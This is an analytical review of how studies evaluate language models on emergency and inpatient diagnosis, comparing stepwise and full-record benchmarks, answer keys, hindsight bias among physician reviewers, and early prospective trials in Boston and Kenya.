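Wu and colleagues ran their main comparison on 400 of the 9,302 visits, spread across 19 groups of diagnoses. All ten models were open-weight, so anyone can download them, and none was among the strongest models of late 2026. The table shows their results when they were given only text. Dangerous misses are again scores of 1 or 2 on a time-critical condition, and 139 of the 400 visits were for such a condition.

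| Model | Average score (1–5) | Dangerous misses | Median cost | Requests for tests not in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | 30.2% | $105 | 11% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | 24.5% | $374 | 21% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 | 3.08 | 25.9% | $420 | 60% |
| MedGemma-27B | 3.03 | 34.5% | $332 | 40% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.98 | 35.3% | $341 | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.97 | 39.6% | $328 | 18% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.91 | 37.4% | $425 | 33% |
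| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.86 | 40.3% | $419 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.82 | 36.0% | $389 | 45% |
| Lingshu-32B | 2.73 | 45.3% | $326 | 33% |

Qwen3.8-27B was the most accurate model and the cheapest, but it named the cause of the pain in only about half of the visits. It also missed 42 of the 139 time-critical conditions, compared with 34 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The average score doesn't reflect this difference, which matters more to patients than the 0.08-point gap between the two models.

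Lung clots were the easiest diagnosis, with 75% of answers correct across the ten models, because one scan is enough to diagnose them. Models ordered that scan for 77% of the patients with a clot, and they were right 84% of the time with the scan and 44% without it. Heart attacks were harder because doctors often diagnose them from a change in test results over several hours. When models missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at only one of three available troponin results.

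In 45% of the failed visits, the same model also failed when it received all the evidence at once, so choosing better tests would probably not have helped. In some of these visits the model misread the evidence, typically by letting one striking finding, such as a sign of heart failure, outweigh the rest. In others, the decisive evidence may have been missing from the record, or the discharge diagnosis may have been wrong or based on later findings. In the remaining 55%, the model did better once someone else had chosen the evidence, so a full-record test would not have revealed these failures.

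Nine of the ten models accept images, and Wu and colleagues tested these again with the actual ECG tracing alongside the machine's report. The average scores of seven models changed by less than 0.1 points, and those of the two smallest Qwen models fell by 0.16 and 0.25. Accuracy stayed at 45.0% even among the 40 patients with the type of heart attack that doctors recognise mainly from an ECG. The tracing changed the outcome in 82 of these 360 attempts, but as many answers became wrong as became right.

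In one of the cases that improved with the tracing, the machine's report suggested a possible heart attack in a 62-year-old man. With text only, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B focused on ruling that out and diagnosed muscle pain. When it also had the tracing, it dismissed the machine's suggestion and ordered a CT scan to look for a lung clot. The scan showed a tear in his aorta.

### Four emergency doctors in an unfamiliar system

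Wu and colleagues also asked four emergency doctors from a hospital in Hangzhou, China, to work through the 400 visits, 100 each. The doctors used an on-screen version of the same system, with the same prices. They completed 377 visits, and the team discarded 70 in which the doctor took fewer than two actions or finished in under 30 seconds. On the remaining 307, the doctors were right in 36.8% and Qwen3.8-27B, with ECG images, was right in 57.0%. The doctors missed 33.6% of the time-critical conditions and the model missed 24.8%. The median cost was $613 for the doctors and $105 for the model.

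These figures are weak evidence that the model is better than emergency doctors in general. The doctors read machine-translated cases from a foreign hospital and wrote their diagnoses in Chinese, which the team translated into English for grading. When the team graded 25 of the answers in both Chinese and English, translation alone raised the average score by 0.24 points. The doctors also ordered about three scans per patient, while the model ordered about one. Scans are relatively cheap and quick to get in Chinese emergency departments, so a number that seems excessive at American prices may be normal practice there.

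The four doctors also differed widely. One missed a quarter of the time-critical conditions, and another, who accounted for 55 of the 70 discarded visits, missed half. Among one doctor's patients, the model missed 10 of 23 time-critical conditions and the doctor missed 6. Discarding the hurried visits probably raised the doctors' average, because the answers from those visits scored only 1.80.

### MIRA's simulated emergency department

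Ferber, Kather and colleagues published their study of the AI system MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) in *Nature* in June 2026. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), the researchers recreated more than 500 real cases in a simulated emergency department. MIRA had to question a virtual patient whose answers came from the documented history, whereas EDBench-CP supplies the history as a single block of text. MIRA had eleven tools and more than 85,000 possible actions, including prescribing drugs, scheduling operations and admitting the patient.

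The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA, which ran on OpenAI's older GPT-4o and o1-preview models, correctly diagnosed 88.9% of cases across eight disease groups. On 311 cases that doctors also diagnosed under the same conditions, MIRA was right on 87.8%, four specialists on 78.1%, and a mixed team of specialists and doctors in training on 71.1%. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the 78.1% to six physicians, but Bao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MIRA, report four board-certified physicians, so four is probably right. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* notes that MIRA ordered more blood tests than the doctors but substantially fewer scans.

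MIRA's score is much higher than any in EDBench-CP mainly because its patients were easier to diagnose. The researchers chose patients whose recorded diagnosis was on a short list, and for several of those diagnoses a single test can be enough. MIRA was right in 98.6% of appendicitis cases, for example, but in only 72.4% of pneumonia cases. Real emergency departments also see patients whose pain is never explained, and the most common discharge diagnosis in EDBench-CP is simply "chest pain".

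The comparison with doctors has other weaknesses. The doctors worked in the German system, and the virtual patients may have given clearer answers than real patients would. The models may also have seen MIMIC-IV during training.

The reference standard was the diagnosis in the hospital record, which was not always reliable. Zhang and colleagues adapted MIRA to run on a hospital's own computers and asked doctors to review 181 of its answers without knowing which diagnosis came from the record. In 4.4% of the cases, the doctors considered the system's diagnosis valid although it differed from the recorded one. In another example, the system repeatedly diagnosed an inflamed tag of fat on the bowel, as the radiologist had. The answer counted as wrong because the hospital's coding system had no code for that condition and the hospital had recorded diverticulitis instead.

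### Which question each test answers

A full-record test such as VALID measures whether a model can interpret evidence that other people have collected. It suits a hospital that wants a second opinion after the work-up, or a check on the diagnoses in a discharge summary. A stepwise test also measures whether the model can decide what to look for and when to stop, which matters if doctors are to rely on it while they are still ordering tests.

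A good result on a finished record is therefore weak evidence about the stepwise task. Gemma-4-31B would have looked like one of the best models in a full-record test, but it was average when it had to choose its own evidence. Nobody has tested VALID's ten models on its Johannesburg records both with the full record and step by step, so the size of the difference there is unknown. It could be larger than in Boston, because VALID excluded patients who had not had the essential test for the suspected condition, so its models were given records in which a doctor had already correctly decided to order that test.

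Neither design can provide the result of a test that nobody did. Suppose a patient in Boston had a small lung clot, but her doctors never ordered a CT scan and sent her home with a diagnosis of muscle pain. In the stepwise test, a model that suspected the clot would pay $281 for the scan and receive no result. If it diagnosed a clot anyway, the grader would mark it wrong against the discharge diagnosis. A model that received the whole work-up at once would do no better, because it wouldn't have the scan either. VALID's specialists might have suspected the clot from her file, but they could not have ordered the scan.

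## The first day's record against the whole stay

Wu and colleagues withheld evidence until a model requested it. A simpler design cuts every record off at a fixed time, then tests the model again on a longer version. Two recent studies did this, one in an intensive care unit in Shenzhen and one in an emergency department in Boston. When the models saw more of the record, their scores fell in Shenzhen but rose in Boston. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the correct answer at each time point.

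### Intensive care patients in Shenzhen

*Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* (Yin et al., 2026) covers 184 patients admitted to the emergency intensive care unit at Peking University Shenzhen Hospital between April 2025 and March 2026. Yin and colleagues screened 199 consecutive patients and excluded, among others, those who died or left within 24 hours and those whose diagnosis specialists still disputed after a joint consultation. About a fifth of the 184 had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and another fifth had severe pneumonia. The median stay in the unit was 4.6 days.

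The first version of each record contained the emergency department's work-up and the first 24 hours in intensive care. The second added everything up to discharge, including specialists' notes, tissue reports and genetic tests for germs. The team deleted text that stated a diagnosis but kept descriptions of findings, such as what a pathologist saw under the microscope. Yin and colleagues list treatment outcomes as part of the second version but later report removing them, so it is unclear whether the models could see which treatments had worked.

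Qiyuan 3.0.1, Qwen3-32B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 each read both versions. Qiyuan is a critical care model that the equipment maker Mindray built by training Alibaba's Qwen3-32B further. The main measure was top-1 accuracy.

Three intensive care specialists, each with more than ten years' experience, set the reference diagnoses, working separately and without seeing the models' answers. A wider group of specialists settled their disagreements. The three agreed closely on the primary diagnosis, with a kappa of 0.82. They gave two diagnoses for each patient, one for the first day and one for the whole stay, and the team graded each model answer against the diagnosis for the same period.

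Yin and colleagues told the specialists to base the first-day diagnosis only on the first 24 hours of data, but do not make clear whether they also withheld the later pages. If the specialists had the complete file, hindsight may have influenced their first-day diagnoses.

| Model | Correct from the first 24 hours | Correct from the whole stay | Change in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiyuan 3.0.1 | 126 of 184 (68.5%) | 118 (64.1%) | −8 |
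| DeepSeek V3.1 | 126 (68.5%) | 105 (57.1%) | −21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 119 (64.7%) | 109 (59.2%) | −10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 107 (58.2%) | 95 (51.6%) | −12 |

Qiyuan, the specialised model, tied with DeepSeek on the first day's record. With the whole stay it came first, but its lead of nine patients over GPT-5.1 could easily be chance. In a pilot with 30 patients, Qiyuan had beaten GPT-5.1 by 72% to 54%, and the team made the full study large enough to detect a gap of that size, but the gap there was only five points. Qiyuan reliably beat Qwen3-32B, the model it came from, on the whole stay. It was the best of the four models on severe pneumonia (23 of 36 patients, against 14 for GPT-5.1) and the worst on sepsis (17 of 39, against 23 for both GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek).

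The order of the models also depends on how strictly the team matched diagnoses. Two researchers accepted an answer without a matching ICD-10 code if it meant the same thing clinically, and nearly two-thirds of the correct whole-stay answers were accepted this way. Without those answers, Qiyuan would have 47 correct, Qwen3-32B 40, DeepSeek 37 and GPT-5.1 31. Yin and colleagues report that the order stayed the same under strict matching, which does not fit these figures.

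All four models did worse with the record of the whole stay than with the first day's, although none of the drops is large enough to rule out chance. The models read the same patients' records, so the four drops are not independent evidence. Yin and colleagues suggest that long records may make important findings hard to spot, or that models are poor at following changes over time. A simpler possibility is that the expected diagnosis became harder to match. On the first day, "septic shock" may be the most specific diagnosis anyone can justify, and models and specialists can easily agree on it. By discharge, the specialists may know which organ the infection started in and expect the model to name it. Also grading the first-day answers against the final diagnoses would have helped to separate these explanations, but the team does not report doing so.

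### Emergency patients in Boston

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) used one final diagnosis per patient throughout. Most of its experiments used written teaching cases, but one used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, all of whom were later admitted. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), included 79 patients and reported nearly the same scores.

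The researchers took the information available at three moments:

- **Triage:** age, sex, main complaint, first vital signs, and the nurse's note and presumed diagnosis.
- **Emergency doctor's evaluation:** the history, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's written reasoning.
- **Admission to a ward or intensive care:** the admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan.

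At each moment, OpenAI's models o1 and GPT-4o and two experienced internal medicine physicians listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers kept at most five from each. Two other internists, both on the research team, established the true diagnosis. They each read the entire medical record and resolved their disagreements in person. Unlike VALID's specialists, they had records of follow-up visits after the admission.

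The same two internists then graded every list from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written it. To hide who wrote each list, a language model had first spelled out abbreviations and put the lists into one format. This worked, since one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. Before discussing their grades, they gave the same grade to only 54% of the lists (kappa 0.51).

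The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it (a grade of 4 or 5).

| Reader | Triage | Emergency doctor's evaluation | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 55 (72.4%) | 62 (81.6%) |
| Physician 1 | 42 (55.3%) | 47 (61.8%) | 60 (78.9%) |
| Physician 2 | 38 (50.0%) | 40 (52.6%) | 53 (69.7%) |

o1 led at every point, though Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two. PrecepTron, the small judge that Buckley and colleagues trained, later regraded the lists from all three moments with the same overall result.

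o1's average lead over the two physicians was 14 points at triage, 15 after the emergency doctor's evaluation and 7 at admission. Brodeur and colleagues describe the gap as widest at triage, where there is least information. A letter to *Science*, reprinted in allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the model's advantage shrinks as information accumulates. The scores support this only in part, because the lead shrank only at the last step.

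By then the record contained the admitting team's assessment, which usually includes a likely diagnosis. All the readers could repeat that diagnosis, so the admission scores partly measure how well the hospital's doctors had done, and one would expect a narrower gap.

### What the text leaves out

In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things), Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, objects to the headlines about this experiment. She points out that it used only two physicians, both internists, who rarely work at triage. She also argues that an emergency doctor's first aim is to find conditions that could kill the patient. A doctor limited to five diagnoses for chest pain would list a heart attack before heartburn, even if heartburn were more likely, and would lose marks if it turned out to be heartburn. She would rather know how often each reader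 missed a deadly diagnosis.

Brodeur and colleagues ran a similar test on 18 teaching cases. Given the triage information, o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, named a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly better than the physicians or the older GPT-4.

The records were also text only. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a competing medical AI project, told the Science Media Centre that the model had "no imaging, no ECG, no patient in front of you". Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors and one of its two graders, says in Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that he hears the hesitation in a patient's voice, phones other people and investigates. He says models are good at combining information that a physician has already gathered.

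These omissions probably matter most at triage. A nurse can see that a patient is grey, sweating and clutching his chest, but a two-line note may not capture all of this. By admission, staff have written down much of what they saw and heard. The two physicians in the experiment also had only the text, so they lacked an advantage they would have had at the bedside. o1's lead at triage is therefore good evidence that it interprets a short note better than these two internists, but weaker evidence that it would beat a doctor who can see the patient.

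Rodman told NPR that the model would probably have done less well with the very long file of someone who had spent a month in the hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The falling scores in Shenzhen are consistent with his guess but could have other causes.

The same report describes a patient whose diagnosis depended on the older parts of the record. The patient had a lung clot, improved and then got worse, and the medical team suspected that the medicine was failing. The model used the patient's history of lupus, an immune disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested this as the cause.

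### Choosing the moment and the answer key

Suppose that 100 patients arrive with the same fever, breathlessness and swollen ankles. After a week of tests, 70 turn out to have pneumonia and 30 heart failure, but nothing in the first day's record distinguishes them. The best first-day answer is pneumonia for everyone, and specialists who see only that day's record would give it too. A model that does the same scores 100% against the specialists but 70% against the final diagnoses, which no model could reliably beat from the first day's record alone.

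The model then reads the whole record and misinterprets the tests of 10 patients, so its accuracy is 90%. For the same answers, accuracy falls from 100% to 90% under the Shenzhen method, which uses a separate answer key for each moment, and rises from 70% to 90% under the Boston method, which uses only the final diagnosis as the key.

The first day's record tests whether a model weighs incomplete evidence sensibly, while the record of the whole stay tests whether it can combine many results into one account. The answer key determines how far the score reflects either skill.

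| Evidence the model reads | Answer key | What the score measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Experts' opinion of the same evidence | Judgement, compared with that of experts | Shenzhen, first 24 hours |
| First hours | Final diagnosis | Judgement, limited by how predictable the outcome was | Boston, triage |
| Whole stay | Final diagnosis | Synthesis | Shenzhen, whole stay; VALID's diagnosis grade |
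| Whole stay | Experts' later list of what was plausible at admission | Reconstruction of earlier doubts | VALID's differential grade |

The scoring rule can exaggerate the difference between early and late tasks. In a study of 21 models led by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, all the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they did poorly at listing possible diagnoses earlier on. 2 Minute Medicine reports that every model failed more than 80% of the time on that earlier task, counting any answer that was not fully correct as a failure. A list with four of five expected conditions would fail, so complete lists were rare, but incomplete ones could still be useful.

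### VALID's differential at admission

Bassett and colleagues asked the models and the specialists which conditions were plausible when the patient arrived. Both had already read the whole record, so they had to answer as if they had not seen the later entries.

In the invented case of the 61-year-old woman, Monday's list included a lung clot, which Wednesday's scan ruled out. A specialist who reads the file afterwards may leave the clot off the list because it now seems far-fetched. VALID deducts marks for extra conditions, so a model that kept the clot would lose marks even though its list was safer and would have led a doctor to order the scan. A model could also make the opposite error by including her kidney injury, which had not yet happened on Monday.

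Access to the outcome also makes part of the task too easy. The final diagnosis nearly always belongs on the admission list, so a model given the culture result can include it without any skill at early diagnosis. The rest of the list depends largely on how many rejected diagnoses each writer chooses to mention.

The scores suggest that such habits matter. Gemini 3 Pro came second of the ten models on the diagnosis grade but sixth on the differential, and GPT-5 Mini's ranks were the reverse. The re-score panels also agreed least with the first panels on the differential grade.

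The ward is also at a disadvantage because any doctor who wrote a list on the first day lacked the later results, while the jury graded that list against one by specialists who had them. Missing lists probably lowered the ward's differential grade more than this did, because that grade averaged the same on the Balanced and Discordant cases, although the ward's diagnosis grade was lower on the Discordant ones.

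The differential has the smallest weight in both composite scores, so these problems hardly change VALID's overall ranking. But because of them, GPT-5.1's differential grade of 3.04 is not evidence of how well it would advise a doctor on the first evening. To measure that, the team could have given the specialists only the first day's notes and results, locked their list, and then released the rest of the file for the final diagnosis. The models would have needed a second request per case, which would have cost at most about 50 US cents extra for the most expensive model.

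## What a review of finished records cannot show

Cutting a record off on the first evening limits how much a model reads, but it does not change what the doctors chose to write down, what went unrecorded at the bedside, or which patients the researchers left out. These gaps affect the specialists and the ward's score as well as the models.

### Notes written around a working diagnosis

Doctors ask questions and order tests to check for the conditions they suspect, so a file holds more evidence about those conditions than about others. In the invented case, a doctor who thinks of pneumonia asks the 61-year-old woman about cough and phlegm. A doctor who thinks of heart failure also asks whether she wakes at night short of breath, and looks at the veins in her neck. If the notes don't mention waking at night, a later reader cannot tell whether she slept well or nobody asked.

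Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed 347 admissions to general medical wards at five Swiss hospitals and found a diagnostic error in 52. In 40 of the 52, the doctors had considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all. In 31, they had ordered a test that the patient needed late or not at all.

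One of these patients arrived with fever, a racing heart and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed a skin infection, but a very high D-dimer made them worry about a lung clot too, so they started blood thinners. When the patient's blood pressure fell overnight, they blamed a clot. The next morning the patient needed emergency surgery for necrotising fasciitis, a fast-spreading infection that destroys the tissue under the skin. A model that reads the finished file will easily name the disease because the file includes the operation. With only the first night's notes, it would have had to reach that diagnosis despite several entries about clots.

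The notes may also contain the ward's diagnoses, since Bassett and colleagues do not describe removing them. Copying alone cannot explain the models' lead, because a model that repeated the ward's diagnosis would only match the ward's S3 of 2.50, and GPT-5.1 scored 3.35. But a model could start from the ward's diagnosis, correct it where the results disagreed, and add what the ward had left out. VALID would then have compared the ward with a second reader who had seen the ward's answer. Its scores would be a poor guide to how the same models perform in a small hospital where no senior doctor has written an opinion.

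The specialists read the same opinions as the model. If they followed a mistaken one, a model that corrected it would lose marks. How often this happened is unknown.

Wu and colleagues rewrote their Boston histories to keep such opinions from the models. One could argue for leaving the opinions in, because a model used in a hospital would read them too. Running the models both ways would have shown how much they depend on the ward staff's opinions. For GPT-5.1, a second run on 300 cases would have cost about $45, though somebody would first have had to mark the opinions in every file.

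### Judging care when the outcome is known

The best-known experiment on hindsight in medical review is reported in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991). The researchers took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and the patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only the outcome, so that a temporary injury became a plausible permanent one or the reverse. They divided the cases at random into two sets and asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

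When the injury changed from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When it changed from permanent to temporary, the share rose by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, ran a similar test with 191 Dutch doctors, mostly in emergency medicine. Each doctor read four short cases. Each case randomly ended well, ended badly, or stopped before the outcome. The doctors rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

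| Case | Care adequate: bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome | Estimated risk: bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% | 32% | 15% | 20% |
| Injury | 9% | 31% | 43% | 44% | 32% | 32% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% | 62% | 49% | 38% |
| Headache | No reliable difference | | | 8% | 7% | 7% |

The last three columns measure hindsight bias directly. Doctors who knew that the patient with abdominal pain had done badly judged that outcome about twice as likely as doctors who read the same case without being told how it ended. The headache case showed no effect, perhaps because the care was excellent and every doctor could see that a bad outcome would be rare. The effect seems largest when the care is debatable, and VALID chose more than half of its reviewed cases because they were disputed.

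The same effect can occur with diagnostic decisions. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored trainees' decisions in six cases with ambiguous diagnoses. Only the final sentence of each case varied. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, close to the 5 that counted as insufficient.

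Seniority does not seem to protect against hindsight bias, so VALID's use of senior specialists is no safeguard. Plaum and colleagues found no effect of clinical experience, as did a 2019 British experiment described in St Emlyn's Blog's *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*. Radiologists who know what happened to a patient also interpret the chest X-ray differently from those who don't, according to a commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site.

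These experiments asked doctors to judge other doctors, whereas VALID's specialists mainly had to name diseases. For that task, later results such as Friday's sputum culture are legitimate evidence, and ignoring them would make a specialist a worse judge of what the patient had. The problem arises when researchers use a diagnosis made with all the results to grade one that a doctor wrote down before those results came in. Bassett and colleagues took the ward's diagnoses from "routine clinical documentation" but do not report which day it was from. If they used Tuesday's note in the invented case, the ward would lose marks for missing the heart failure that Thursday's ultrasound revealed. If they used the discharge summary, the ward's doctors would have had the same results as the specialists.

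Marx and colleagues tried to limit hindsight bias by reading every file in date order, starting with what the doctors knew at admission. They still list it among their study's weaknesses, since a reviewer who reads to the end can always revise an earlier impression. The commentary on AHRQ PSNet recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers. Hiding it works for judging a decision but not for establishing the diagnosis, so a careful study would need a separate group of doctors for each task.

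### Patients who never had the decisive test

VALID excluded patients who had not had the essential test for the suspected condition. Bassett and colleagues note in their introduction that public hospitals in poorer countries often have few specialists and limited access to tests, so this rule probably excluded some of the patients for whom a model's advice would matter most.

The rule also treats similar patients differently. Suppose two patients each have a lung clot and neither has had a CT scan. The first patient's doctor suspected a clot, but the scanner was broken. The rule excludes that file because it lacks the essential test for the suspected condition. The second patient's doctor suspected pneumonia and ordered a chest X-ray, so the rule counts that file as complete and keeps it. The specialists may well agree with the pneumonia diagnosis, because nothing in the file proves a clot.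 The study would then count a wrong diagnosis as correct and leave out the patient whose doctor suspected the right condition.

The rule makes sense because, without the X-ray or scan, the specialists would have had to guess, and guesses are a poor standard for grading the models. But the team could have kept these patients as a separate group and asked the specialists which test they would order next, or how they would treat the patient if no test was available. Grading the models on those questions would have come closer to testing the help that an under-equipped hospital needs.

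### Whether the ward is a fair comparator

The ward doctors, the models and the specialists did not work from the same information.

| | Ward doctors | Models | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw and questioned the patient | Yes | No | No |
| Knew things that nobody wrote down | Yes | No | No |
| Results from late in the stay | Only as they arrived | All at once | All at once |
| Response to treatment | Only after starting treatment | In the notes, if someone recorded it | In the notes, if someone recorded it |
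| Could order another test | Yes | No | No |
| What the researchers asked for | Nothing | Diagnoses, differential and reasoning | Diagnoses, differential and reasoning |

Response to treatment can be strong evidence for a diagnosis. If the invented patient's fever goes down on antibiotics but her ankles stay swollen until she gets a drug that removes fluid, a reader of the finished file has good grounds to diagnose both pneumonia and heart failure. But her doctors had to choose the antibiotics on Monday, before they had that evidence.

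Seeing the patient helps the ward in practice but may lower its score in a study like VALID. Suppose the woman's daughter mentions in the corridor that her mother stopped taking her water tablets a week ago. The doctor correctly adds heart failure to the list but doesn't write down why. Months later, two specialists read the file, find little support for heart failure at that point, and reject the ward's diagnosis, so the reference standard is wrong. A model that reads the same file will probably make the same mistake.

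Bassett and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that an AI tool has to be measured against care as hospitals deliver it, with time pressure and incomplete notes. That argument holds only for a hospital that wants to know whether a model would write a better list of diagnoses for the file than its doctors now do. The comparison cannot show whether models diagnose better than doctors, because the doctors were not trying to produce the answer that the study graded.

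A fairer test of skill would give the same records and instructions to doctors of the same grade who had not treated the patients. Having one doctor read each of the 300 cases would have cost about $6,000, assuming one reader costs half as much as a specialist pair. VALID already had individual readings from its specialists, but those readings helped to form the reference standard, so the specialists' scores would be too high.

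### Error rates from record review

Marx and colleagues counted a diagnostic error only when the doctors had missed a chance to make the correct diagnosis in time. By this definition, a doctor who diagnoses a viral infection on Monday, when nothing points to anything else, has not made an error even if a culture on Friday shows that the diagnosis was wrong. The Swiss rate of 15% therefore cannot be compared with the 46% of ward diagnoses that VALID's specialists rejected.

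*Another Step in the Journey to Combat Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients* (Ahmed and Niven, 2024) describes a much larger American review, led by Andrew Auerbach. It covered 2,428 patients at 29 academic hospitals who had died or moved to intensive care after their second day. Two trained physicians reviewed each record, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers found a diagnostic error in 550 patients (23%), and the error harmed 77% of them. They judged that an error had contributed to 6.6% of the 1,863 deaths.

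Jeffrey Schnipper, one of the researchers, warned in a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital that the study does not show how often diagnostic errors occur in hospitals overall, because it sampled only patients who had died or deteriorated. Every reviewer also knew the patient's outcome. In the hindsight experiments, such knowledge made doctors judge more harshly, so it may account for some of the 23%.

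It is harder to tell how far two reviewers would have agreed. *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients* (Auerbach, Astik and colleagues, 2023) is a smaller study of 257 patients under investigation for COVID-19, in which each pair of reviewers examined and discussed a case together and entered one verdict. The team trained its reviewers on practice cases and had experts recheck every tenth real case, which probably made the verdicts more consistent. But a joint verdict doesn't show whether the reviewers disagreed at first, and neither do the diagnoses of VALID's pairs.

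The two Swiss reviewers worked separately and gave the same verdict for 299 of 347 patients (86%). The kappa was only 0.43, because most patients had no error and chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement. Both reviewers found an error in just 18 patients, and they disagreed about 48 others. After discussion, with help from senior colleagues, they classed 32 of those 48 as errors. Most of the errors in the final count therefore came from cases on which the two internists had first disagreed.

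*Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a review of 2,064 consultations in English general practice, had the same pattern. Overall agreement between two reviewers was 79%, but of the 207 consultations in which at least one saw a missed opportunity, both saw one in only 35 (17%). Practice did not improve agreement on missed opportunities, which was lower in the second half of the reviews than in the first.

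Reviewers agree more about what happened to a patient than about whether it could have been prevented. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, different doctors read the same 19 hospital records. The kappa for their agreement was 0.66 on whether care had harmed the patient, but only 0.03 on whether the harm was preventable. The sample is tiny, but the other studies found a difference in the same direction. This is a reason to trust VALID's diagnosis grade more than its safety grade, which depends on predicting what would have happened to the patient under different treatment.

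### One hospital in Johannesburg

All of VALID's patients came from one large teaching hospital. Bassett and colleagues list this as a limitation and explain that they could not get data from other hospitals. The ranking of the models is the result most likely to hold elsewhere, because each model read the same files and the three jurors mostly agreed on the ranking.

The models' lead over the ward is much less likely to carry over to other hospitals, since it depends on how one hospital staffs its wards and keeps its notes. American hospitals, for example, list conditions in detail for billing, and the Boston admissions in MIMIC-IV had about 14 codes each. VALID's scoring rule rewards a full list, so a ward like that might have scored considerably higher even if its doctors were no more skilled. In a district hospital without a CT scanner or a radiologist, both the ward and the models would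 have less information, and the gap between them could widen or narrow.

Evidence from record reviews is mixed on how much hospitals differ. Ahmed and Niven report wide variation in error rates across the 29 American centres. Marx and colleagues found no significant difference between their one large referral hospital and four smaller ones, but all five belong to the same network and share an electronic record system.

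### Trials with patients

A model that scores well on old records may still fail to help a new patient, because the doctor may ignore its advice, the advice may repeat what the doctor already knew, or the patient may have recovered anyway. In their journal submission, Bassett and colleagues call for prospective evaluation, in which researchers follow patients from the start. Their April paper already cites several such studies, all outside hospital wards.

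Peter Brodeur, who led the Boston emergency experiment, also led *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) at a primary care clinic of the same hospital. In this study, 100 adults described their problem in a text chat to AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about the illness and presented possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat by video link and never had to stop one for safety. Eight weeks later, the researchers took each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%.

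Blinded evaluators rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients. They rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective, qualities that one would expect to depend on knowing the patient and the clinic.

Incorporation bias may have raised the 90% figure, because the clinicians received the chat and AMIE's list before the appointment, and AMIE's suggestions could have influenced the diagnoses they recorded. The patients were also a select group who spoke English, had a single non-psychiatric complaint, and could use a computer. Since every patient used AMIE, the study cannot show whether it helped anyone.

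*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Kenya designed to answer that question. It follows a safety study by Agweyu's group on a language model in African primary care, which Bassett and colleagues cite. The trial ran from April to July 2025 at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, treat most patients. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have a language model inside the electronic record and 51 to work without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

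Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the model and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the model. The trial found no safety problem, and any benefit is probably small.

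The records, by contrast, clearly improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the notes (1.68) appropriate when the officer had the model. Yet the researchers found no difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. This is the most important result for anyone interpreting VALID, whose comparison with the ward also depends on recorded diagnoses, because it suggests that a tool can make records look much better to experts while patients do about as well as before.

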